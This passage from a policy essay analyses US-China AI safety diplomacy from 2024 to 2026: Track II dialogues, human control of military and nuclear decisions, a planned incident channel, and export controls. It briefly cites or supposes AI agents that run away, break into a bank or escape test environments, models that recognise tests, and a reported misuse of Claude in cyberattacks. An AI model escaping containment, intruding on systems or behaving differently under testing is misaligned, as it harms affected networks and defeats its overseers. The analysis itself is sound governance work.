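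In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a more recent joint paper with Kahl, Xiao and Sun Chenghao, Sisson divides an AI-related military crisis into four phases: something starts it, a machine acts, the action has effects, and the harmed country responds. Sisson wants this model to discourage descriptions of events, "actual and imagined", and direct attention to concepts and values.

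Under this model, participants still have to choose which dangers to discuss. Sisson offers three criteria: risk (probability multiplied by seriousness), the number of ways a crisis could happen, and how soon the technology will be ready. These criteria can lead to different priorities. Suppose that each year an AI early-warning system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that scores 1,000,000 for harm, and a drone boat has a 1 in 5 chance of a collision that scores 100. The expected annual harm is 1,000 from the warning system and 20 from the boat. But if drone boats are already at sea and the warning system is ten years away, the boat ranks first on readiness.

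Even the ranking by risk can change with the assumed probabilities. If the chance of a false warning were 1 in 100,000, the expected harm from one would fall to 10, below that of the collision. Sisson acknowledges that there is no widely accepted way to estimate such probabilities. Sun suggests prioritizing technology close to deployment while watching for less mature systems that might advance suddenly. This approach seems more workable for people who can't use real accident data.

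Talks are easier when they avoid discussing deployments, but they can establish less. Experts can compare an American directive with a Chinese position paper, but neither document shows how much time an operator gets to reject a target that a machine has chosen.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings had reported seven months earlier that the experts had reached the same understanding. At the January 2025 event, Kahl said the participants were "proud" that the presidents had endorsed the principle. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, credited the glossary for the progress. That is doubtful, because the experts had reached their nuclear understanding months before they published the glossary in August 2024.

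People outside the dialogue give a different explanation. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from a Washington think tank, attributes the agreement to "a year of grinding diplomacy" between officials and doesn't mention Track II. The United States had already adopted the principle for its own nuclear weapons in 2022, so American officials didn't need experts to suggest it. The two explanations are compatible, because the dialogue may have shown American officials that well-connected Chinese experts would accept the idea, and officials may then have negotiated the agreement.

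Edelman, a current participant, made a smaller claim in his July 2026 conversation with Ryan Hass, published by Brookings. He said Track II could never claim more access than official talks but would hopefully contribute better ideas. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing with the CISS team, says that Track II talks on military AI have had "tangible policy impact", but gives no example.

Negotiating records that cited the experts' work would be much better evidence of the dialogue's influence than the order of events. So would testimony from an official who took no part in the dialogue, especially a Chinese official, since China's agreement was in doubt. Evidence would also be stronger if the governments adopted a distinctive idea, such as the Chinese team's five-level scale, because human control of nuclear weapons is obvious enough that officials could have thought of it themselves.

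Judging the influence of these dialogues requires counting the ones that failed to influence policy as well. In 2021 the Carnegie and Shanghai experts warned that cyberattacks could become entangled with nuclear command, but Jiang (2026) reports that US-China policy did not reflect their points. Both dialogues involved serious institutions and dealt with nuclear command, but the presidents later endorsed a conclusion from only one. This may be because the presidents could affirm human control without giving up anything they wanted, whereas a promise to stay out of each other's command networks would restrict their spying.

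### The 2026 understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. He called AI "SI", for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the understanding in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and no major operation should be launched "without a human being involved".

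These versions differ greatly in what they would forbid. If a general ordered an attack by 500 drones that choose their own targets, the attack would break a rule that humans take part in every military decision, and probably also a ban on autonomy in major actions. But it would comply with a rule about launching operations, because the general launched it.

The Chinese account doesn't settle which version is right. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It doesn't mention military decisions. It presents the remark as Xi's view of what should happen, whereas it uses the words "the two sides agreed" for a plan to build stable relations.

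Xinhua's omission doesn't show that Bessent was wrong. Chinese officials may have agreed privately but preferred not to publicise a limit on their military, or Bessent may have read a specific promise into a general remark. A joint text or confirmation from China's defence ministry would settle whether China agreed. Nine days after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

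Several experts had publicly proposed something similar. Sun suggested in June 2026 that the two countries extend the nuclear principle to other strategic weapons, and begin working out which ones in Track II talks. Kahl had proposed requiring a human to authorise any use of weapons when American and Chinese forces meet in peacetime, for example when a fighter intercepts a patrol aircraft. CNAS urged Trump in May to bring conventional weapons into the talks. With so many similar proposals, it would be difficult to trace the understanding to any one of them.

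### Can unverifiable promises be useful?

Kahl explains that agreements on military AI are hard to check because the same hacking software can run on civilian and military networks, and a drone that uses AI can look exactly like one that doesn't. Inspectors would need to look inside the systems, which could expose weaknesses or help a spy. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity expert on the Chinese team, saw this problem in talks on cyberspace, where governments agreed on norms but could not verify behaviour, and accused one another of breaking the norms.

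Another problem with promising human involvement is that the person's role can be purely symbolic, as Sun warns. If an operator has five seconds to approve each of 200 targets that a computer selects, a human is involved in every approval. But in the American glossary on the Brookings website, "meaningful human control" requires informed, conscious decisions and enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and few people could meet that standard in five seconds.

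Critics can also point out that the two governments have avoided more demanding texts. China-US Focus reports that Beijing declined to sign an American declaration on responsible military AI that more than 50 governments support. In February 2026, 35 countries signed a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, but China and the United States did not, according to RealClearWire's *The summit Trump should schedule after Beijing* (2026).

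The objection about verification is weaker for nuclear weapons than for conventional ones. Neither government gains if a machine starts a nuclear war by mistake, so the 2024 principle resembles Stein's rule for the crossroads, which needs little policing. A government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might still want automatic retaliation. With conventional weapons, a side that lets machines fire without waiting for approval may win an exchange against a side that waits. Each side then has a reason to cheat, so the 2026 understanding would need the kind of verification that Kahl finds difficult.

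Supporters reply that a simple principle gives later negotiators something to build on. Kahl would add a promise not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command and communications, a subject close to one the Carnegie and Shanghai experts raised in 2021. Sun wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt the 2024 principle. Because he considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, he also proposes dividing nuclear systems into steps and examining the risk AI poses at each one. Qi's analysis supports this, because he expects AI to be embedded at many points in the system, where it could mislead the human who formally makes the decision.

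Progress since 2024 gives this reply only limited support. CNAS found that Trump and Xi had not discussed AI in depth when they met in South Korea in October 2025, and that no further talks had followed by May 2026. The Shenzhen understanding would extend the principle if it covers conventional weapons, as Bessent described. Until Beijing confirms that, the understanding is better evidence that Washington wanted to build on the 2024 statement than that both governments did.

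Some of Kahl's other proposals would be easier to check. The two militaries could notify each other of drone swarm exercises, share written testing procedures but not code, and agree never to use AI to fake messages on official channels. If one side held a large exercise without warning, the other might well see it.

### Why most AI safety talks still avoid the subject

CNAS considers military AI the easiest subject for the two governments to make progress on. It argues that both want to avoid unintended escalation, whereas distrust over COVID-19 complicates talks on misuse, and companies in the two countries compete for customers. This is a reasonable case for official talks, where the participants can know how their forces operate. Sun is more cautious even about official talks, and advises both governments to deepen the principles they already share before starting substantive military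 dialogue.

Most AI scientists have no security clearance, so they don't know how their country's military uses AI, and colleagues who do know may not be free to tell them. In a session on current weapons, they would mostly be guessing. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue reduces this problem by inviting retired officers and former defence officials, who know what questions to ask even if they can't discuss secrets.

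The legal risk is also greater. American arms-export rules can treat explaining weapons technology to a foreign citizen as an export, and they bar most such exports to China. China's counter-espionage law, broadened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security. Lawyers could probably approve a discussion of published doctrine, but they can't review a scientist's answer to an unexpected technical question beforehand, so a company may decide that the meeting isn't worth the risk.

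Participants may face suspicion at home even if they break no law. Exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories ended amid accusations of spying, although their approved topics were defensive. Similar worries may be why some members of the CISS team are anonymous. Xiao has said that new sanctions make the dialogue harder to hold. A university scientist whose grants and visas depend on official goodwill has more to lose than a retired general with a long record of service.

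There is also a positive reason to exclude military AI. Xu and Sun (2024) argue in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that scientists can help depoliticise talks by focusing on technical work such as safety benchmarks and testing protocols. Lu likewise finds that common ground is easier to reach on safety than on the behaviour of states. Adding weapons to the agenda of such a meeting could drive away the participants who make it useful.

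Safety talks that exclude military AI leave out the setting where losing control of an AI system could be most dangerous. The American glossary has an entry for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which includes a technical failure that sets off a chain reaction governments can't stop quickly, or at all. Scientists who study loss of control only in company laboratories will not consider how a frightened commander would respond to it.

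A separate forum can cover some of this. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, cite the U.S. and Chinese militaries' official talks on safety at sea as evidence that such channels can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see a benefit. Scientists can also contribute without discussing weapons. The memos on how AI fails, which Meserole valued so highly, covered questions that any AI safety meeting could take up, such as why a model that performs well in testing makes mistakes in unfamiliar conditions. Retired officers could then work out what the same mistake would mean on a warship.

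## What the two governments chose to discuss, 2024 to 2026

Official talks are evidence of which topics Washington and Beijing will accept. They have held two publicly reported rounds of talks on AI risks, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI at their three summits in 2026.

### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Delegations from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, the Foreign Ministry's senior official for North America, led the Chinese side.

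The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of the most advanced systems, and told reporters beforehand that they would not negotiate over technology restrictions. The Chinese wanted to discuss those restrictions and to promote the United Nations as the main forum for governing AI. Afterwards, the White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI, while Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions and suppression. The delegations issued no joint statement and announced no date for a second round.

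The two sides mostly talked past each other in Geneva, but AI Safety in China credits the talks with leading to the statement on human control of nuclear weapons later that year. If that is right, the meeting was still useful. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

China had more success with its agenda at the United Nations. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, and the United States co-sponsored it. Washington apparently did not object to the subject but did not want to use a rare bilateral meeting to discuss it.

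### How the agenda grew in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry then announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but it named no topics. Treasury Secretary Bessent named one topic, keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had hinted at a wider agenda by proposing a "race to the top" on safety and saying the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to start.

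In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property would top the agenda when Xi visited Washington in September. The two governments did not mention intellectual property in what they later published about their AI dialogue.

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* that they agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line. Bessent told CNBC that he hoped to work out protocols for the main risks, which he listed as runaway agents, non-state actors, and non-state actors in cyberspace. This added loss of control to the American list of risks, which already included misuse.

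China's commerce ministry confirmed that He and Bessent led the discussion. The ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations and said that follow-up work would go through the same mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials led the Geneva talks, whereas the officials in charge in 2026 also negotiate tariffs. They are senior enough to get decisions made, but a trade dispute could now stop the AI talks as well. The tariff truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. It will also be hard to keep chips out of a trade negotiation.

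The presidents endorsed the dialogue and the incident channel at the end of Xi's visit on 25 September. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

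On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public description of the agenda in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". At the same dinner, Xie called for cooperation and careful management of differences. Two days later, China Daily supported dialogue in an editorial but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports to China.

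Nearly everything known about the agenda comes from Bessent. Chinese statements have confirmed that the dialogue covers "risks and benefits" and that there will be an incident channel, but they have not listed pre-release testing or non-state misuse as topics. Beijing may well accept both, but until it says so, Bessent's list shows only the topics that Washington wanted to discuss and Beijing did not publicly reject.

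### Whether the November round took place

Both governments had promised another exchange by the end of November, and it was still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two days later, Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They discussed AI, but Xinhua's account does not mention a round of the dialogue, and no public report by early December appears to describe one.

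The dialogue therefore seems not to have taken place when planned, unless the governments count the presidents' conversation or officials met without announcing it. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, which could fit either possibility. What the presidents said about AI is also unclear. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails but doesn't specify them, and it is a weak source for a claim that the Chinese account doesn't support. The best-documented American claim is Bessent's, that the presidents agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

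The new Board of Trade, which the presidents set up in the same series of summits, did meet. It held its first session by video on 13 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry announced the session on the day of the Shenzhen summit, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. George Chen, a consultant, told Ng that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides may want to start with something that shows results. The trade board also has a defined task, choosing goods for tariff cuts, while the AI dialogue has only a promise to exchange views. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

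### The American and Chinese accounts compared

The two governments published almost the same text on AI in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant lines of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese version.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
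|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

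Some of these differences probably came from translation or hurried drafting. An exchange in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. The difference between "established" and "agree on the establishment" matters little, because China's commerce ministry had already reported a first session.

The two governments use different names for the technology, and translation does not fully explain the difference. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Either Beijing agreed to the term and then ignored it, or the White House overstated what Beijing had agreed to. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix on Bessent's November speech, put the Chinese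 words for "super intelligence" in quotation marks.

AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human abilities. An official who took "SI incident" in that sense could decide that the channel did not cover an accident with an ordinary AI model. Bessent clearly uses the term for existing technology, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. But Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi had not gone into a definition, and the governments would do better to agree on one before an accident.

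Both versions use the phrase "risks and benefits," which allows very different agendas. American officials have talked mainly about risks. The word "benefits" would also let Chinese officials raise the economic and development topics common on Chinese experts' lists, and perhaps access to technology.

Below its eight numbered items, the Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Military crises and AI incidents would therefore have separate channels. If an AI system damaged a naval network, however, the two governments might not know at first which channel to use.

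The accounts of Shenzhen have much less in common. Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions are compatible if the two countries make only bilateral arrangements, and most of Bessent's proposals are bilateral. They would be hard to reconcile if Beijing wanted the United Nations to adopt any agreement they reached, as it did in Geneva.

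### Why non-state misuse is attractive, and where agreement ends

Each government has an interest in stopping criminals and terrorists from using AI to attack it, and gains little when they attack the other. A pathogen spreads across borders, and a hacker who can shut down an American hospital can usually shut down a Chinese one. Officials can also discuss these threats without blaming either government, at least in general terms.

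The two governments already cooperate against other private offenders. The September list records joint drug investigations that led to dozens of arrests, and in Shenzhen Xi said work against online fraud had produced good results. In these cases, police can exchange evidence about people both governments want to arrest. Cooperating against misuse of AI is harder when the governments disagree about who the offender is, or when the remedy would restrict their own companies.

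Open-weight models raise the second problem, because their developers cannot close a suspicious user's account. Taken literally, Bessent's aim of stopping the spread of powerful models to non-state actors would require limits on publication, but both governments favour open models at home. A narrower agreement might cover the tests a developer should run before publishing a model and let each government keep its own policy on release.

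After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that hackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American companies to keep their lead, AsiaOne reported. China could hardly agree to that remedy. He also turned a shared danger into a complaint about one country's products, the kind of complaint that had made avoiding the topic attractive.

A separate dispute concerns the copying of American models. A developer can send a rival's model many questions and train its own model to produce similar answers, a technique called distillation. Distillation is normal when a company uses it on its own models, but American companies usually forbid customers to use it to build competing ones. A White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship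 summit* (2026).

Distillation can also affect safety, because the copy may acquire the original's skills without its safeguards. But a private Chinese AI company is literally a non-state actor, so American officials could argue that keeping powerful models from non-state actors includes keeping them from such companies. Beijing would certainly reject that reading. Even a technical session on fake accounts would be awkward, because terrorists and copiers both use them to hide who they are. An American company that explained how it detects terrorists would also help copiers avoid detection.

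The two governments disagree most sharply about who counts as an offender when a state hires or tolerates the hackers. In July 2021 the United States and its allies accused China's Ministry of State Security of using criminal contract hackers, and attributed attacks on Microsoft's email servers to hackers associated with the ministry. Beijing denied the accusations, and regularly accuses American agencies of hacking Chinese institutions. In 2024 leaked files showed that i-Soon, a private Chinese company, was selling hacking services to government agencies. AI is already part of this dispute. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's model Claude to attack about thirty organisations.

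Negotiators could define the forbidden conduct by attacker or by act, and each approach has a drawback. If an agreement covers attacks by non-state actors, a government can excuse a contractor by saying he works for the state, or deny responsibility by saying he doesn't. If it covers particular acts, such as attacks on hospitals or power grids, the attacker's identity doesn't matter, but the agreement also restricts the governments' own hackers. Xiao Qian's proposed "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities define it by act. These lists would be easier to apply, but intelligence agencies would find them harder to accept.

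### The 2015 agreement on cyber theft

The United States and China have already had trouble with a cyber agreement that depended on facts neither could check. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

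The qualification was deliberate, because the United States spies on foreign companies for national security reasons and did not want to promise to stop. It wanted China to stop stealing designs and passing them to Chinese businesses. The agreement therefore allowed or forbade the same intrusion depending on its purpose. A hacker could steal the plans of a jet engine to help the air force assess a rival's aircraft, but not to help a national manufacturer build a competing engine. A victim could find out which files had been taken but not why, and the same plans could serve both purposes.

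The promise may have had some effect at first. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that intrusions by groups it believed were based in China had fallen sharply. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye also pointed to military reforms in China and earlier American pressure. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise, which Beijing denied.

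Distrust over intent, which Kimmel blames for the agreement's failure, probably wasn't the only cause. The two countries were in a trade war by 2018, and even a clearer text might not have survived it. The useful lesson is that "intent", "non-state" and "accidental" all refer to something one party knows and the other has to guess. Experts could mark each such word in a draft and look for an observable substitute, such as whether a government acted within a fixed time after receiving evidence.

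The 2015 agreement also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime with a hotline, and the two sides ran a tabletop exercise in 2016. These parts did not require anyone to judge motives. Officials could ask each other for help with an investigation and see whether it arrived. The cybercrime dialogue met three times before Obama left office, more often than the AI dialogue has met so far.

### What the incident channel would have to settle

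The strongest reason for an AI incident channel is that a government may mistake a malfunction for an attack, a danger that Xiao has also raised. If an AI agent that an American company was testing broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing would see an American intrusion. Washington could use the channel to explain quickly what had happened. Neither government would gain from fighting over a mistake, so the situation is close to what Stein calls common aversion.

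Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, but the two governments have not published a definition of "serious". His example in September was an attack by runaway AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. He held OpenAI's management responsible, "not a swarm of agents", according to the Hong Kong newspaper. The case shows that a definition would have to cover whether an incident counts if it stays within one country, whether it counts if the company stopped it in time, and how soon a company must tell its own government, since Washington cannot warn Beijing about an incident it has not heard of.

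A low threshold would produce too many alerts. Suppose companies in one country notice 1,000 odd events a year, of which 10 are serious. If officials pass on 90% of the serious events and mistakenly pass on 5% of the others, they send 9 useful alerts and about 50 useless ones. Fewer than one alert in six is useful, and recipients may stop paying attention. A stricter rule might pass on only 60% of the serious events and 0.5% of the others, which gives 6 useful alerts and about 5 useless ones. Just over half the alerts are then useful, but officials miss 4 serious events instead of 1. Specialists could discuss this trade-off using invented cases.

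Alerts also give information away. A warning that describes a software flaw could help the receiver attack systems that still have it. A warning that an AI system escaped its test environment suggests how capable that system is. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued in July that safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may help persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say little. A first message could reveal less by giving only the time, the affected network, what the sender is doing about it and whom to contact.

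The receiver then has to believe the message, but a government that had attacked on purpose could also call it an accident. As in the Green-Land and Blue-Land role-play, the claim is more believable from a country with a record of safety work, so exchanges about testing would make the incident channel more effective.

The governments also have not said who would answer. An existing line, a telephone link that the two defence ministries set up in 2008, failed at this point in February 2023. On 4 February, immediately after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing refused the call, though people often describe it as unanswered, and its defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. For Chinese leaders, taking the call would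 have been a political act at a moment when they wanted to show anger.

An AI channel could fail in the same way if it required a conversation between ministers. It would be more robust if a duty officer could receive a written alert and acknowledge it without waiting for political approval. Some people have compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link set up between Moscow and Washington in 1963. Its operators exchanged test messages every hour, so using it was routine long before a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking.

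It is also unclear whether finance officials are the right people to run such a channel. Bessent and He can reach their presidents, but in an emergency a trade team is unlikely to know whether an AI agent can be shut down. The people who do know may work for regulators, intelligence agencies or, most often, AI companies.

### Which official topics unofficial talks had rehearsed

Experts had discussed most of the official topics before the governments took them up. The details that the governments have left open are also largely missing from published accounts of unofficial talks.

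| Official topic | Earlier unofficial work | What published accounts leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of military decisions | The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, from 2019 | What human involvement requires for conventional weapons |
| Non-state misuse | Brookings-Tsinghua essays; the IDAIS meeting in London in April 2026 | Hackers who work for a state; copying of models |
| Runaway AI systems | IDAIS meetings from 2023 | What a government should do when another country's system escapes |
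| Testing before release | IDAIS and the Singapore Consensus | How to compare methods when some American tests are classified |
| Incident alerts | Shanahan's role-play; IDAIS in Venice; proposals by Xiao and Chan | Thresholds, staffing and what follows an alert |

The London scientists discussed non-state misuse a month before Bessent named it, but that doesn't show that the officials borrowed these topics, because new models that could find software flaws had alarmed both groups. Rehearsal probably helped more modestly, by giving each government access to people who already knew the other side's vocabulary.

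Model copying is the clearest case of a topic that reached the official agenda without visible preparation. Asia Times expected intellectual property to be near the top of the agenda in September, yet none of the published statements from scientists' dialogues deals with distillation. AI scientists are badly placed to discuss it because some work for companies that accuse others of copying or are accused of it themselves. Trade lawyers and retired officials might do better in a separate meeting. They could start with a factual question that doesn't require anyone to admit theft, such as how a developer could show where its training data came from.

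Incident alerts need different preparation. Former duty officers, company security staff and AI testers could run an exercise in which one team's AI agent malfunctions and the other team sees only an intrusion. The first team would have to write the opening message, decide who should send it, and find out how long the other team waits before it assumes the intrusion is deliberate.

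## Export controls and Taiwan: reasons for leaving them out and the cost

Most AI safety talks between American and Chinese experts leave out export controls and Taiwan, and there are good reasons to do so, especially for Taiwan. But both disputes can affect the talks even when they are off the agenda. In November 2026, the US tightened its chip controls in the same week that Trump and Xi met and discussed AI.

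### The case for leaving them out

People at an unofficial meeting can't change either policy. Even the department in charge of American export controls seems to have had a limited say in the newest ones. The Commerce Department issued the November rule, but according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. Anyone who wants to influence the rule can send comments to the government until 19 January 2027, which is probably more useful than raising objections with foreign scientists.

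Scientists' lack of power to change export controls isn't enough reason to leave the topic out, because they can't ban dangerous training runs either. But few officials have settled views on how to test a model that recognises tests, so they may welcome scientists' ideas. They have less need for such ideas on chips, because both governments settled their views long ago and employ people to defend them.

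On export controls and Taiwan, participants would mostly recite official positions. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 17 November the Chinese Foreign Ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and going against what the two sides had agreed. China's commerce ministry made the same two complaints that day. Beijing's position on Taiwan is that the island is part of China and an internal matter. Washington acknowledges that position without endorsing it, and sells the island arms. A scholar from Beijing who departed from the official position, even in private, would take a serious personal risk, so the other participants would learn little that they couldn't have read at home.

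Export controls and Taiwan can also be discussed in other channels. Kimmel, the former diplomat, wants export controls to stay in the economic channels, which are busy. China's commerce ministry counted the September 2026 trade talks as the eighth round. Taiwan is a matter for presidents and foreign ministers.

Finally, a single complaint can take up a whole meeting. Kimmel recalls that past efforts "devolved into energetic airings of grievances", and the official AI meeting in Geneva in 2024 went similarly. In his Brookings conversation with Edelman, Hass called that meeting "shambolic" and attributed its failure to mismatched expectations of the agenda. If so, excluding chips without telling the other side would not have helped.

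The case for leaving out Taiwan is stronger than the case for leaving out export controls, because AI scientists have no special knowledge of the island's status but know a great deal about what a given number of chips can do. The longest-running dialogue, between Brookings and Tsinghua, doesn't seem to exclude political disagreements completely. Edelman said its participants try to represent the realities of the relationship fully, and he counted the wider political relationship among the main obstacles they face.

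### Verification brings chips back

Checking how a country uses its AI computing power requires knowing how much it has. A declaration of 10,000 chips is of little use if the owner has another 5,000 undeclared.

Export controls give Chinese companies a reason not to declare smuggled chips. Suppose a company bought 8,000 chips legally and 2,000 from smugglers. If it declares all 10,000, it may expose its suppliers to prosecution. If it declares only 8,000, its declaration is false and a fifth of its computing power is outside the agreement. Negotiators might have to offer an amnesty, which they couldn't do without discussing export controls.

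Renting makes chips even harder to count. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities began investigating in 2024 whether it had broken export controls, and the case was still open in November 2026. The authorities could ask the manufacturer for sales records and had help from the Singapore police, but inspectors under an AI agreement might not have either.

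The November rule requires much of the information that an AI agreement would need. Suppliers must get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold.

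The rule also counts linked data centres as one system. A Chinese company that rented 400 H100s at each of two linked sites would exceed the threshold, although neither site would alone. Inspectors checking a limit on training runs would face the same problem, because a developer could split a run between sites. The rule exempts the systems that online retailers and social media companies use to recommend content, so somebody has to find out whether a set of chips is choosing videos for users or training a new model. That is also a central question in verifying an AI agreement.

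Chinese officials have already objected to one possible method, location tracking in exported chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers to add location tracking to exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A Chinese engineer who hears a proposal for location checks at a safety meeting is likely to remember that episode.

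If talks on verification cover computing power, chips will come up, but the organiser can still exclude the question of who should be allowed to buy them. Some other kinds of verification, such as proving that a reported test result is genuine, don't require counting chips.

### Suspicion in both capitals

Chinese commentators object that Washington wants to talk about shared dangers while it holds China back. Xiao wrote in September that the United States was keen to discuss the risks of advanced AI but was also treating China's progress as a strategic threat and expanding sanctions and export controls. She recounts that Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, had floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies after a dispute over copied models, and that China's commerce ministry had called such ideas "AI hegemonism".

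The distribution of computing power makes this suspicion understandable. According to a United Nations scientific panel cited by Brookings, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. An agreement to stop adding capacity would preserve this five-to-one American lead. In Plan A, a scenario Kimmel discusses, the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Kimmel thinks Beijing may see such proposals as a covert way to contain its rise. The proposal would look even worse at a meeting where nobody was allowed to mention chip controls.

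American critics have the opposite complaint. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, believes China sees Washington's wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions and close the gap in AI, according to the news site Domino Theory. Kimmel describes a vocal camp that thinks Beijing benefits just from drawing out negotiations, because this delays changes to the status quo. He partly agrees, but thinks both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing.

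Some former officials answer these critics by pointing to what Washington learns from talks. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued that without talks the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow). A Chinese security official could quote those words as a reason to keep scientists from attending talks.

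No agenda will satisfy both sets of critics. Leaving chips out supports the Chinese complaint, while adding them gives Beijing a place to ask for concessions, as the Americans fear. Organisers could at least state in the programme that excluding the subject implies no view on it. Diplomats often use "without prejudice" clauses for this purpose. A Chinese participant could then show the programme to colleagues who ask why the meeting ignored chips.

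### Does rivalry over chips make developers hurry?

If competition over chips makes developers rush, talks that leave chips out do not address a main source of danger. But people disagree about whether chip controls make developers rush or give them more time.

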